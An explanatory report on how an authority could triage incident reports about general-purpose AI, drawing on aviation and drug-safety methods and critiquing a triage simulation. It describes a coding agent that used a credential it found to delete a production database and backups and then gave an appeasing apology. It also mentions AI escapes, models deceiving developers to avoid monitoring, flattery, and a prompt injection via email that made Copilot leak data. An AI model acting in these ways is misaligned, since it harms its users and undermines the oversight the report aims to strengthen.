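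Members would also preserve the agent's prompts, actions and permissions. An Nvidia executive compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder, because it records everything the agent does. These records could make AI incidents easier to investigate than many drug reactions, for which the assessor may have only a two-line report from a busy doctor. SAFE would then look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend ways to prevent them.

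The main objection to the SAFE proposal, made by Gabriel Accascina in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, is that it has no independent public body in NASA's role. Accascina is a pilot and former UN official who once reported his own mistake to NASA. SAFE would consist of participating organisations, with governments only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina does not want governments to run SAFE, but he wants public-interest institutions to help define the categories from the start. He also wants lessons to be public by default, even though the reports are confidential.

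In the comments, a reader named Justin Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that encourages pilots to report to NASA. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see that an aircraft is in the wrong place without anyone reporting it, whereas the public learned of the recent AI escapes only when the companies chose to disclose them. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

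Flores's objection seems more serious to me. An independent host might make companies more willing to share information, but it could not protect them from lawsuits or fines, and the draft offers no formal protection either. Nvidia says companies want to take part anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents, were not members of the alliance in August. Hugging Face, which was among the victims, was a member, so SAFE might at least receive reports from those affected.

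The Open Secure AI Alliance joined the Linux Foundation on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents SAFE as a request for comments, and there is no sign that SAFE has started to accept reports.

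## Simulated triage policies for reports about general-purpose AI

No authority has published how it ranks the AI incident reports it receives, so outsiders cannot compare triage policies on real cases. In 2025 Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca instead simulated an authority that receives more reports about general-purpose AI than it can handle. A project of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre provided most of the funding, but the conclusions are the researchers' own.

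The simulation assumes that an AI authority has capacity for half its workload. Some overload is plausible. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a reporting system needs a lasting commitment of staff and money, and the American cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reports may cost billions of dollars to administer and review over ten years. However, how overloaded an AI authority would be is a guess.

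### Three sources and one score

The simulated reports come from three sources. Community reports average 25 a month and come from people who swap prompts and discoveries on forums such as Reddit and Discord. Crowdsourced reports average 12 a month and come from contests and public testing platforms, some of which offer prizes. Expert reports average 5 a month and come from specialist groups, such as those that test whether a model knows how to make biological weapons. If these rates stayed constant, about 630 reports would arrive in 15 months, 375 of them from the community and 75 from experts.

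Each report has a handling cost, an accessibility value *a* and a potential damage *d*. Accessibility means how easily people could get the harmful result from the model. The last two values determine the priority:

priority = log(1 + a × d)

The reports below are invented, and the logarithm is the natural one.

| | a | d | a × d | Priority | Handling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community report of a trick that gets past a filter | 8 | 50 | 400 | 5.99 | 1 |
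| Expert report of a dangerous capability | 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 3 |

The expert report ranks first because its damage is five times as great, while its accessibility is only halved. The logarithm does not change this order, since a larger product always has a larger logarithm. It matters only if somebody adds priorities together.

The simulation's formula has no term for whether a report is true, so a frightening but mistaken report about a bioweapon would go to the top of the queue. Uppsala's vigiRank, by contrast, scores evidence but not harm.

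### The four policies and their results

The simplest policy handles reports in order of arrival, another picks them at random, and a third takes the highest-priority reports first. The fourth also considers priority but balances the selection across types of risk, so that a run of high-scoring reports about hacking, for example, cannot keep staff from ever reading one about medical advice.

The researchers ran each policy 100 times over 15 simulated months and calculated the mean damage of the reports it handled, in the model's arbitrary units.

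| Policy | Mean damage of handled reports | Compared with first come, first served |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 1.0 times |
| Random | 205 | 1.1 times |
| Highest priority | 559 | 3.1 times |
| Priority balanced across risk types | 458 | 2.5 times |

Neither of the first two policies considers damage, so the difference between 181 and 205 roughly indicates how much two policies can differ for other reasons. Both priority policies differ from the first two by much more than that. Balancing lowered the mean by 18% compared with pure priority, but kept 73% of pure priority's improvement over first come, first served.

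The priority policy predictably scored highest, because a policy that selects reports partly for their damage will almost always end up with more damaging reports. The simulation adds an estimate of how large the gain is, but that estimate depends on how the researchers distributed damage among the reports. If every report had been about equally damaging, all four policies would have scored about the same.

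The threefold difference also overstates the protection. A policy that handles half the reports without regard to damage will deal with about half the total damage, so even a perfect policy could only double that amount if the same reports arrived under both. The mean damage per handled report can triple only if the priority policy handles fewer reports. With an overall mean of 181 to 205, it can reach 559 only if the policy handles at most 32% to 37% of reports. This limit is looser if the priority policy changes which reports arrive, as it does in this model.

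Real staff would also have to estimate accessibility and damage, whereas the simulation gives the authority the correct scores. If half the scores were right and the other half were shuffled among the reports, the priority policy's mean would fall from 559 to about 382, halfway to the random policy's 205. Errors on that scale are realistic, given that the two people who classified incidents for MIT's tracker agreed only modestly on severity.

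### Reporters who learn what gets handled

The more original part of the model is its feedback. Sources send more reports when the authority handles their earlier ones and fewer when it ignores them. Risks the authority neglects can lead to new reports.

Suppose that a source's reports rise by 5% a month if the authority usually handles them and fall by 5% a month if it usually does not. (These percentages are invented.) If the authority favours experts, their reports rise from 5 a month to about 10 after 15 months, while community reports fall from 25 to about 12. An official looking only at these counts might conclude that expert-level dangers had doubled and everyday ones had halved, although the danger from the models and their users had not changed.

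The return of neglected risks works against this by adding reports from the sources that the authority ignores. But a risk that returns with the same low score will probably be passed over again, so it takes up space in the queue without moving up.

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca conclude that the priority policies deal better with high-impact risks, especially those that experts identify, but may neglect systemic problems that the wider community reports. They warn that this could distort the authority's picture of the risks.

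The simulation's design partly determines the conclusion about experts. The researchers assigned expert reports greater damage from the start, so these reports get higher priority and are handled, and the feedback rule then makes experts report more. Each step follows from an assumption, so the growth in expert reports is not evidence that real experts find the worst problems or that real authorities will favour them.

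The assumption may still be right, since a group that tests models for knowledge of weapons is looking for graver harms than most people on a prompt-sharing forum. A fairer test would give all three sources the same range of damage. If expert reports still grew, the cause would have to be something else, such as differences in accessibility or an early chance advantage that the feedback amplified.

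Real reporters seem to respond to how a system treats them, as air traffic controllers did when they gained protection from punishment. But their example does not show how many people stop reporting when nobody acts on their reports.

The model also leaves out reports from developers, which the EU and California have made compulsory. A company with a legal duty to report cannot legally stop because its last report got no reply. It might put less effort into the next one, but the number of reports should fall much less than it would with volunteers.

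### The test on ChatGPT conversations

The researchers also tried their policies on real data, including 152,296 ChatGPT conversations labelled toxic. These came from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to the chatbot in return for sharing their chats. The researchers measured damage by a toxicity score and accessibility by the number of turns in the conversation.

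The conversations are a more natural mixture than computer-generated numbers, but they cannot validate much of the model. Nobody had reported them to an authority that handled some and ignored others, so they contain no information about whether ignoring reports discourages people from reporting. They also cannot show independently that the priority policy finds harm, because a policy that selects conversations with high toxicity scores will produce a high-scoring selection whether or not the scores are related to harm.

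There is good reason to doubt that they do. In *WildChat*, 88.5% of the toxic user messages were sexual. Some sexual content is gravely harmful, but much of it only breaks a company's rules. A polite chatbot message recommending the wrong dose of a medicine would get a toxicity score near zero, as would most of the commands that OpenAI's models could have used to break into Hugging Face.

The threshold was also low. *ShareChat* (2025), a later collection of chatbot conversations, used the same two detectors and reports that one of them, Detoxify, labels a message toxic if its score is above 0.1. The other, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 2.9% of user messages in *ShareChat* and 6.05% in *WildChat*. This suggests that people who accepted the offer of free access were not typical chatbot users.

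The detectors were also unreliable on this kind of text. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested several on hand-labelled messages to an open-source chatbot. When OpenAI's tool flagged a message as toxic, it was right 84% of the time, but it found only 12% of the toxic messages. Detectors have probably improved since then, but even one that matched these labels perfectly would not show how much harm a message could do, because the labels recorded only whether it was toxic.

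Using the number of turns as accessibility is even harder to justify. Suppose one conversation has 20 turns and a toxicity score of 0.2, and another has 2 turns and a score of 0.95. Multiplying turns by toxicity gives priorities of 4 and 1.9, so the longer, less toxic conversation ranks first. Scaling up every toxicity score by a factor of a thousand would not change the order.

A long conversation normally suggests that the harmful result was difficult to get. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024) take this view in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, and Cebrian also worked on the simulation. They compare three conversations that all lead to instructions for making a bomb. One uses an elaborate film plot, another uses a short coded message, and the third uses two simple requests. They consider the third the most worrying because almost anyone could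 do it. On this view, a low number of turns should raise the accessibility value.

One argument for the simulation's use of conversation length is that, in about 40,000 attempts to make models misbehave, Burden and colleagues found that harmful conversations tended to be longer than harmless ones. Length might therefore be a rough sign that something went wrong, even if it is a bad measure of how easily it happened. But it is a weak sign for models with safety training. Using length and the complexity of the user's messages, the researchers' software ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 82% of the time for a model without safety training, but 62% of the time for a model trained on human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

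### A formula that could favour cheap reports

There is also a problem with the description of the priority policy. Under the printed formula, the authority chooses the set of reports with the largest total priority that fits within its budget. This differs from taking the highest-priority reports first, and can mean passing over those reports.

In the earlier example with two invented reports, an authority that can spend 3 units can handle either the expert report or three community reports like the one in the table.

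| Choice | Total priority | Total damage | Mean damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert report | 6.91 | 250 | 250 |
| Three community reports | 17.98 | 150 | 50 |

The community reports score higher under the formula, although the expert report involves more damage. The logarithm makes this much worse because it shrinks large differences in damage. The expert report would score higher only if its potential damage were more than 16 million instead of 250. If the formula added up a × d without the logarithm, the community reports would still score higher, by 1,200 to 1,000, but any damage above 300 would put the expert report ahead. An authority that followed the printed formula could achieve an excellent total score while spending years on small problems and leaving a catastrophic one unaddressed.

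The results do not appear to come from such a rule. In the simulation, the priority policy handled costlier reports and had the highest mean damage, as would happen if the program worked down the list from the highest priority. The program probably chose reports this way, but anyone who reuses the model should check the code, because the two rules could lead to opposite advice on costly reports.

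### What remains after the objections

If an authority can handle only some of its reports, and a few are much worse than the rest, it should prioritise them by score rather than by order of arrival, as long as the scores are better than guesses. This follows more from arithmetic than from the simulation. The simulation cannot show exactly how much a real authority would gain, because nobody knows how damage is distributed among real reports.

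The case for balancing across risk types is stronger than the 18% reduction in the mean suggests, because that reduction applies only when every score is correct. If half the scores were shuffled, as in the earlier example, the gap between the two priority policies would shrink from about 100 points to about 50. Balancing would also be more useful, because a type of risk wrongly scored as harmless would still get some attention.

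The warning about feedback also still holds, although the strength of the feedback is unknown. It requires only that some people stop reporting when nobody acts on their reports. A fall in reports from a neglected source then cannot show that the problem has gone away, and an authority that sets its priorities by past reports will neglect that source even more.

Losing those reports would matter because automated monitors miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. It also describes systemic harms that look insignificant individually and become severe only in aggregate, so scoring each report separately would rank all of them low.

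Later tests or extensions of the simulation are hard to find. Sidhu and colleagues do not cite it in their review, which still lists whether and how to standardise triage as an open problem. An authority could fairly easily test the effect of feedback on reporting without another simulation, by sending a prompt, specific reply to a randomly chosen half of its voluntary reporters and counting how many in each half report again.

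## Which triage methods carry over to general-purpose AI

A real authority, unlike the simulated one, would have to judge how damaging each reported incident is from incomplete accounts. Aviation and medicine offer several ways to do this, but all of them need changes to suit reports about general-purpose AI.

| Method | What it needs | What AI reports contain now | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
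| Scoring potential severity | The likely outcome and the barriers that remained | Rarely enough about the barriers | A new severity scale and measured weights |
| Statistical screening | Product and harm codes on many reports | Usually the harm, often not the model version | Usage figures from developers |
| A list of events always reviewed | Events that a reader can recognise | Usually enough | Frequent revision |
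| Expert reading | A clear account and a way to ask questions | Depends on the channel | Several kinds of expert, and quick requests for logs |

### An attempted deletion that a permission check stops

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI agent to clear out old test data. The agent mistakes the live customer database for a test copy and sends a command to delete it. The command fails because the agent's account has read-only access. The company loses nothing, so a system that ranked reports by actual harm would put this one near the bottom.

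An analyst using a scheme like ERCS would instead consider what might have happened without the check. That approach carries over easily, and a real case shows how bad the outcome could have been. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental companies lost reservations, and that some could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

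ERCS measures severity by possible deaths and injuries, so the loss of a rental company's records would rank as trivial. A scale for AI would also have to cover how many people depend on the data and whether anyone can restore it.

The barriers are harder to adapt. In the invented case, the agent's training and instructions have already failed. The weights below are also invented, but similar in size to those in ERCS.

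| Barrier | What the analyst assumes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Stopped the deletion | 3 |
| A person has to confirm deletions | Remained | 2 |
| Backups | Remained | 3 |
| Other records from which staff could rebuild the data | Remained | 1 |

The sum is 9, which would give an ERCS score of 5 after halving and rounding up. If instead nobody has to confirm deletions, and an account that can delete the database can also delete the backups, the sum is 4 and the score is 2. That would make the event a thousand times as serious on the ERCS scale, although the company's report might be worded the same in both cases.

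The PocketOS incident shows that this worry is realistic. The company's founder said that the cloud provider, Railway, required no confirmation, and that the backups were close enough to the database for the same command to erase them. Several barriers that would have looked separate on a form therefore failed together. But Railway later restored the data and said that it keeps disaster backups as well as its users' own. An analyst who relied on the founder's first account would have missed that barrier.

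Agents can also respond to a barrier by looking for a way around it. The PocketOS agent had a problem with its credentials in a test environment, then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the data. In the invented case, an analyst should therefore find out what the agent did after the refusal. If it stopped and told someone, the analyst can count the permission check as an effective barrier. If it searched for another password, the check may only have delayed the deletion.

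For all these reasons, aviation's weights would be little better than guesses here. An authority could replace them with measurements. If each point is to mean a tenfold reduction in risk, as in ERCS, then

points = log10(events that reach the barrier ÷ events that get past it)

Suppose that agents attempt 1,000 mistaken deletions.

| Barrier | Events that reach it | Events that get past it | Points |
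|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Confirmation by a person | 10 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Backups | 5 | 4 | 0.1 |

The backups might fail in only one of 100 tests on their own, which would score 2 points. They score 0.1 here because they fail in most of the cases where the other barriers have already failed. Five cases are too few for a reliable figure, but developers could produce more by running agents in mock company systems and switching off barriers one at a time. Developers would have to repeat the tests for new models, which may be better at getting around the same barriers.

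Until somebody has done this, reviewers should not add up weights. They could instead record whether no barrier remained, one remained, or several remained that no single fault could have disabled together. This is crude, but it would rank the attempted deletion above most complaints about rude chatbots.

### Reports by model version and type of harm

Screening for disproportionality requires each report to identify a product and a harm. The following invented reports concern model A1, its successor A2, and a competitor's model B.

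| | Data deleted | Harmful health advice | Private data exposed | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 150 | 60 | 180 | 400 |
| A2 | 24 | 96 | 45 | 135 | 300 |
| B | 14 | 306 | 120 | 360 | 800 |

Deletions make up 8% of the reports about A2 and 2% of the reports about the other two models. This gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4, which is high enough for drug safety software to flag, but A2 may not be unusually dangerous.

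A2 may do more of the work in which deletions can happen. Suppose that companies use A2 mainly as an agent and the other two models mainly as chatbots. A2 carries out 12 million tasks with access to a database, and the other two carry out 6 million between them. There are 24 reports of deletions for A2 and 24 for the other two combined, which is 2 per million tasks for A2 and 4 per million for the others. If people report the same share of deletions for every model, A2 is the safer choice for this work.

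A single fault can also produce many reports. Suppose that 18 of A2's 24 deletions happened on one afternoon because of a faulty connection to one cloud service. Counting those 18 as one fault leaves 7 deletions among 283 reports, and the ratio falls to 1.2. But 18 companies lost data, so the reports are not duplicates. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many. It seems best to keep both counts, using the number of separate faults to look for patterns and the number of victims to decide how urgent each fault is.

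News coverage has a similar effect. If half of A2's 24 reports came from people who reported a deletion only because they had just read about one, the ratio without those reports would be 2.1.

The rows are a problem too, because a medicine can remain the same for decades, but developers change their models often, sometimes without changing the name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an update in April 2025 that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The next month, xAI's chatbot Grok began to mention an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A table organised only by model version would not have shown this change.

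Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to give the exact version of both the model and the system around it. Most users don't know these versions, but a developer could look them up from the date and a conversation number. Separating reports by exact version also leaves fewer in each row. If A2's 24 deletions were spread evenly over six updates, each update would have four, below the European minimum of five for most medicines. Analysts would need to screen both the individual updates and the whole family of versions.

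### Usage logs as a source of exposure data

Some direct evidence shows how misleading AI incident counts can be without exposure data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) compared self-driving car incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while companies reported at least one collision in every month.

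The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", using each source separately. The results agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.06). The paper says the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74. Correcting an error of that size would probably not turn such weak agreement into strong agreement.

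California also requires companies to report the miles their cars drive. The number of incidents reported in the news stayed about level from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall could be due to chance, but nobody could have calculated the rate without the mileage.

For chatbots, outsiders have to assemble such figures from several sources. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support about it. They combined OpenAI's figures on such conversations with estimates of its user numbers and of each chatbot company's share of web traffic.

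| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Harmful responses rose by two-thirds, adding 1.6 million harmful conversations, while their share of these conversations nearly halved. Someone who saw only the rising number would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, but might overlook the increase if they saw only the share. The estimates are rough because they assume that every company's chatbot behaved like ChatGPT. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling.

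Developers could replace most of these assumptions with counts. A medicines regulator may know how many packs a company sold, but not who took the tablets or for how long. A developer that runs a model on its own computers processes every request, so it can count the tasks each version performed and record which tools that version had. It can keep these totals after deleting the conversations, so they need not threaten anyone's privacy. However, developers do not have these counts for models that people download and run themselves.

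With exposure data, an authority can also allow for uneven reporting. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, set out a test for whether a group suffers more harm than average. The test requires the group's share of the population and an upper limit on how much more readily than average its members report harm. If a group appears in reports 1.75 times as often as its size would predict, and over-reports by a factor of at most 1.25, its risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

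Analysts can apply the same arithmetic to model versions. In the invented example, A1 and B performed a third of the database tasks but account for half of the deletions, so their share of deletions is 1.5 times their share of tasks. If over-reporting stays within the same limit, their risk is at least 1.2 times the average. The limit is the weak point, because nobody has measured it for AI and a single news story could push over-reporting past it.

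Exposure data would help less with deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not declare what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported.

For screening, an outside body would need regular totals by version, type of task and available tools, with definitions that stay the same from month to month. It should also be able to recalculate a few totals from the logs, since a company could make its product look safer by counting trivial requests as tasks. For a serious incident, it would need the logs themselves. Ezell and colleagues also propose that developers keep records of every change to a system, and let investigators rerun the same version under secure conditions when an incident is severe enough.

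### Events that someone always reviews

A fixed list is the easiest method to transfer, because it can work from a single report and needs no exposure data. It would do the same job as the European list of designated medical events. An illustrative first version for AI could contain:

- a death or serious injury to which a model may have contributed
- an agent entering a system, or using a credential, without permission
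- a model escaping a test environment, or deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring
- theft or unauthorised alteration of a model's weights
- practical help towards a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon
- irreversible loss of important data or disruption of critical infrastructure, including attempts that only one barrier stopped

Several entries resemble categories in the reporting laws, but the list should be broader than those laws. California's law covers stolen weights only if somebody dies or is injured, but reviewers should read reports of any such theft. The list can be broader because it imposes no duty on companies. For legal duties, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend starting with narrowly defined, severe events and leaving the rest to voluntary reports. They warn that broad or vague duties may discourage people from taking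 part or flood a system with poor data.

The entries should describe things a reader can observe. "Used a credential without permission" is easier to apply and harder to dispute than "loss of control". Wei and Heim describe how carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety when American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key.

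Fixing the list too early is also a risk. Liver failure will mean the same thing in ten years, but a list written for the chatbots of 2022 might have concentrated on offensive text and left out agents that delete databases. Sidhu and colleagues similarly point out that a technology-based classification designed before the models behind today's chatbots would now put most incidents under "other". They also warn that constant revision makes it impossible to compare years.

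An authority could limit both problems by reviewing the list every six months and letting any reviewer add a temporary entry. It should also keep the original narratives so that software can search old reports for a newly listed event. NASA could not run such searches on most of its reports.

### Experts, questions and a random sample

NASA can use pilots and controllers to read reports because nearly all of its reports concern flying. No single profession could cover the reports on general-purpose AI. An engineer may recognise a stolen credential at once but miss a dangerous dose in a chatbot's medical advice, while a pharmacist would probably do the opposite. Each queue of reports therefore needs a reader who understands the harm involved, with an AI specialist available to explain how the system could have produced it.

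People reporting an incident should not have to know which expert they need. Wei and Heim describe one model, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which receives reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards them to the responsible agencies.

Reviewers with more varied expertise may not score reports more consistently. MIT's two reviewers often disagreed, and MIT gives incomplete reports and differences in the reviewers' experience as likely reasons. Mixed expertise could widen those differences, but follow-up questions would help with incomplete reports.

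For the attempted deletion, a reviewer would want to know which version the agent used, what permissions it had, what it did after the refusal, and whether the same account could have reached the backups. These questions are urgent because the evidence may disappear. In 2025, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. If nobody reads a report for six weeks, it may be impossible to investigate. The authority should automatically ask the company to preserve the logs as soon as a report arrives, even if it later ranks the report low.

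The agent's explanation is no substitute for logs. When PocketOS's founder asked the agent what had happened, it produced an apology that said it had guessed instead of checking. Live Science points out that models generate such text from patterns, and may do so to appease the user. The reasoning a model writes while it works is better evidence, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that led to the action.

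Reviewers should also reserve some of their time for a random sample of the reports that would otherwise be stored unread. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each week and staff can study 50 of them. If 5 of those 50 are chosen at random from the low-ranked reports, staff will read 260 low-ranked reports a year. If 1% of low-ranked reports are important, or about 500 a year, the sample has a 93% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are important, the chance falls to 23%.

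Checking the sample would take a tenth of the reviewers' time and could reveal a serious failure, such as a scoring rule that ranks nearly all reports about medical advice too low to be read. But, as with audits of sorting software, finding no failures would not prove that the ranking works. Sampling also gives every source some chance of having its reports read, which should make reporters less likely to stop reporting because they are ignored, as they did in the simulation. Staff should draw some of the sample from each source and type of harm.

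### Objections to borrowing these methods

AI harms vary widely, but this need not rule out a common triage system. A hospital's lost records, a racist hiring decision and a leaked weapon design have little in common, so reviewers can put them in separate queues instead of giving them a common score. They can then compare each report only with others like it, much as assessors compare a drug with others for the same illness.

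Dividing staff between the queues still requires a judgement about how many privacy violations matter as much as one injury, and no formula from aviation can settle that. Separate queues also do little to catch harms so spread out that no individual thinks to report them. Surveys and usage data are better suited to finding those.

Triage only has to identify reports that deserve investigation, so it can work even though the causes of AI failures are hard to establish. OpenAI, for example, was unsure which of several changes had made GPT-4o so flattering. Medicines regulators routinely start investigating before anyone has proved that a drug caused a reaction. Investigators may have an advantage with AI, because they can rerun a model with the same inputs but cannot recreate a patient's illness.

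The advantage disappears if the developer has withdrawn that version or deleted the logs. Outsiders may also be unable to check a fix. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues say the public information was not enough to determine exactly why Copilot had obeyed the instructions or whether the fix was adequate.

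Manipulation is a greater danger than in aviation, because anyone can use a language model to write a hundred plausible complaints about a competitor. An authority can reduce it by asking for a conversation number, which the developer can check against its logs, and by counting independent sources instead of reports. It should never penalise a company on a count alone. However, checking the number lets the accused company influence whether a complaint is judged genuine, and may reveal who complained. People who run a model on their own computers also have no such number to give. An authority that ignored every report without one would lose some of its most useful reports.

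The most serious objection is that companies may withhold reports, and triage only works on reports that are submitted. NASA's success with voluntary reports may be hard to repeat. According to Wei and Heim, a similar NASA scheme attracted only 23 of about 800 American railway companies. They expect competition between AI developers to discourage sharing too.

The best response is to make it risky for companies not to report incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, and creating an independent agency to investigate major incidents. If a customer reports that an AI agent deleted their data and the developer has reported nothing, the authority has a reason to ask the developer why. Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes companies' behaviour.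 Wei and Heim cite a study that found laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%.

This works best when there is a victim or a customer outside the company. If a model deceives its developer during an internal test, employees may be the only witnesses. The authority would then depend on whistleblowers and inspections, and could never be sure how much it had missed.

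### From receipt to feedback

The sequence suggested below combines the methods that seem most likely to work. No authority has tested it as a whole.

1. On the day a report arrives, the authority gives it a permanent case number, stores the original text and sends the number to the reporter. It asks the developer and the business using the model to preserve their logs.
2. Software looks for other reports of the same event, and a person confirms the matches. Staff keep every account, and separately link events that may share a fault.
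3. A reviewer checks the report against the list of events that always get a review. An expert examines any match within one working day. The attempted deletion would qualify if the permission check was the only barrier left.
4. Staff send the remaining reports to queues for different kinds of harm. A reader records the potential severity, the barriers that remained and the strength of the evidence as three separate judgements, so that a frightening but doubtful report does not look the same as a well-documented minor one.
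5. Each queue gets a guaranteed share of the experts' time. They take the highest-ranked reports first, but keep a tenth of the places for the random sample.
6. The experts ask their follow-up questions and request logs where necessary. They then close the case, keep it under observation, start an investigation or alert whoever can fix the problem.
7. Every month, analysts compare model versions and types of harm, using the developers' usage figures. If they find an unusual pattern, they reopen the stored reports behind it.
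8. The authority tells the reporter what it decided and why, and publishes any lesson without identifying details. When it sends an alert, it names the organisation that should act and sets a date for a reply. If no reply comes, the case goes back to a senior reviewer, because a warning can be as easy to ignore as the helicopter hotspots that controllers had identified near Reagan National.
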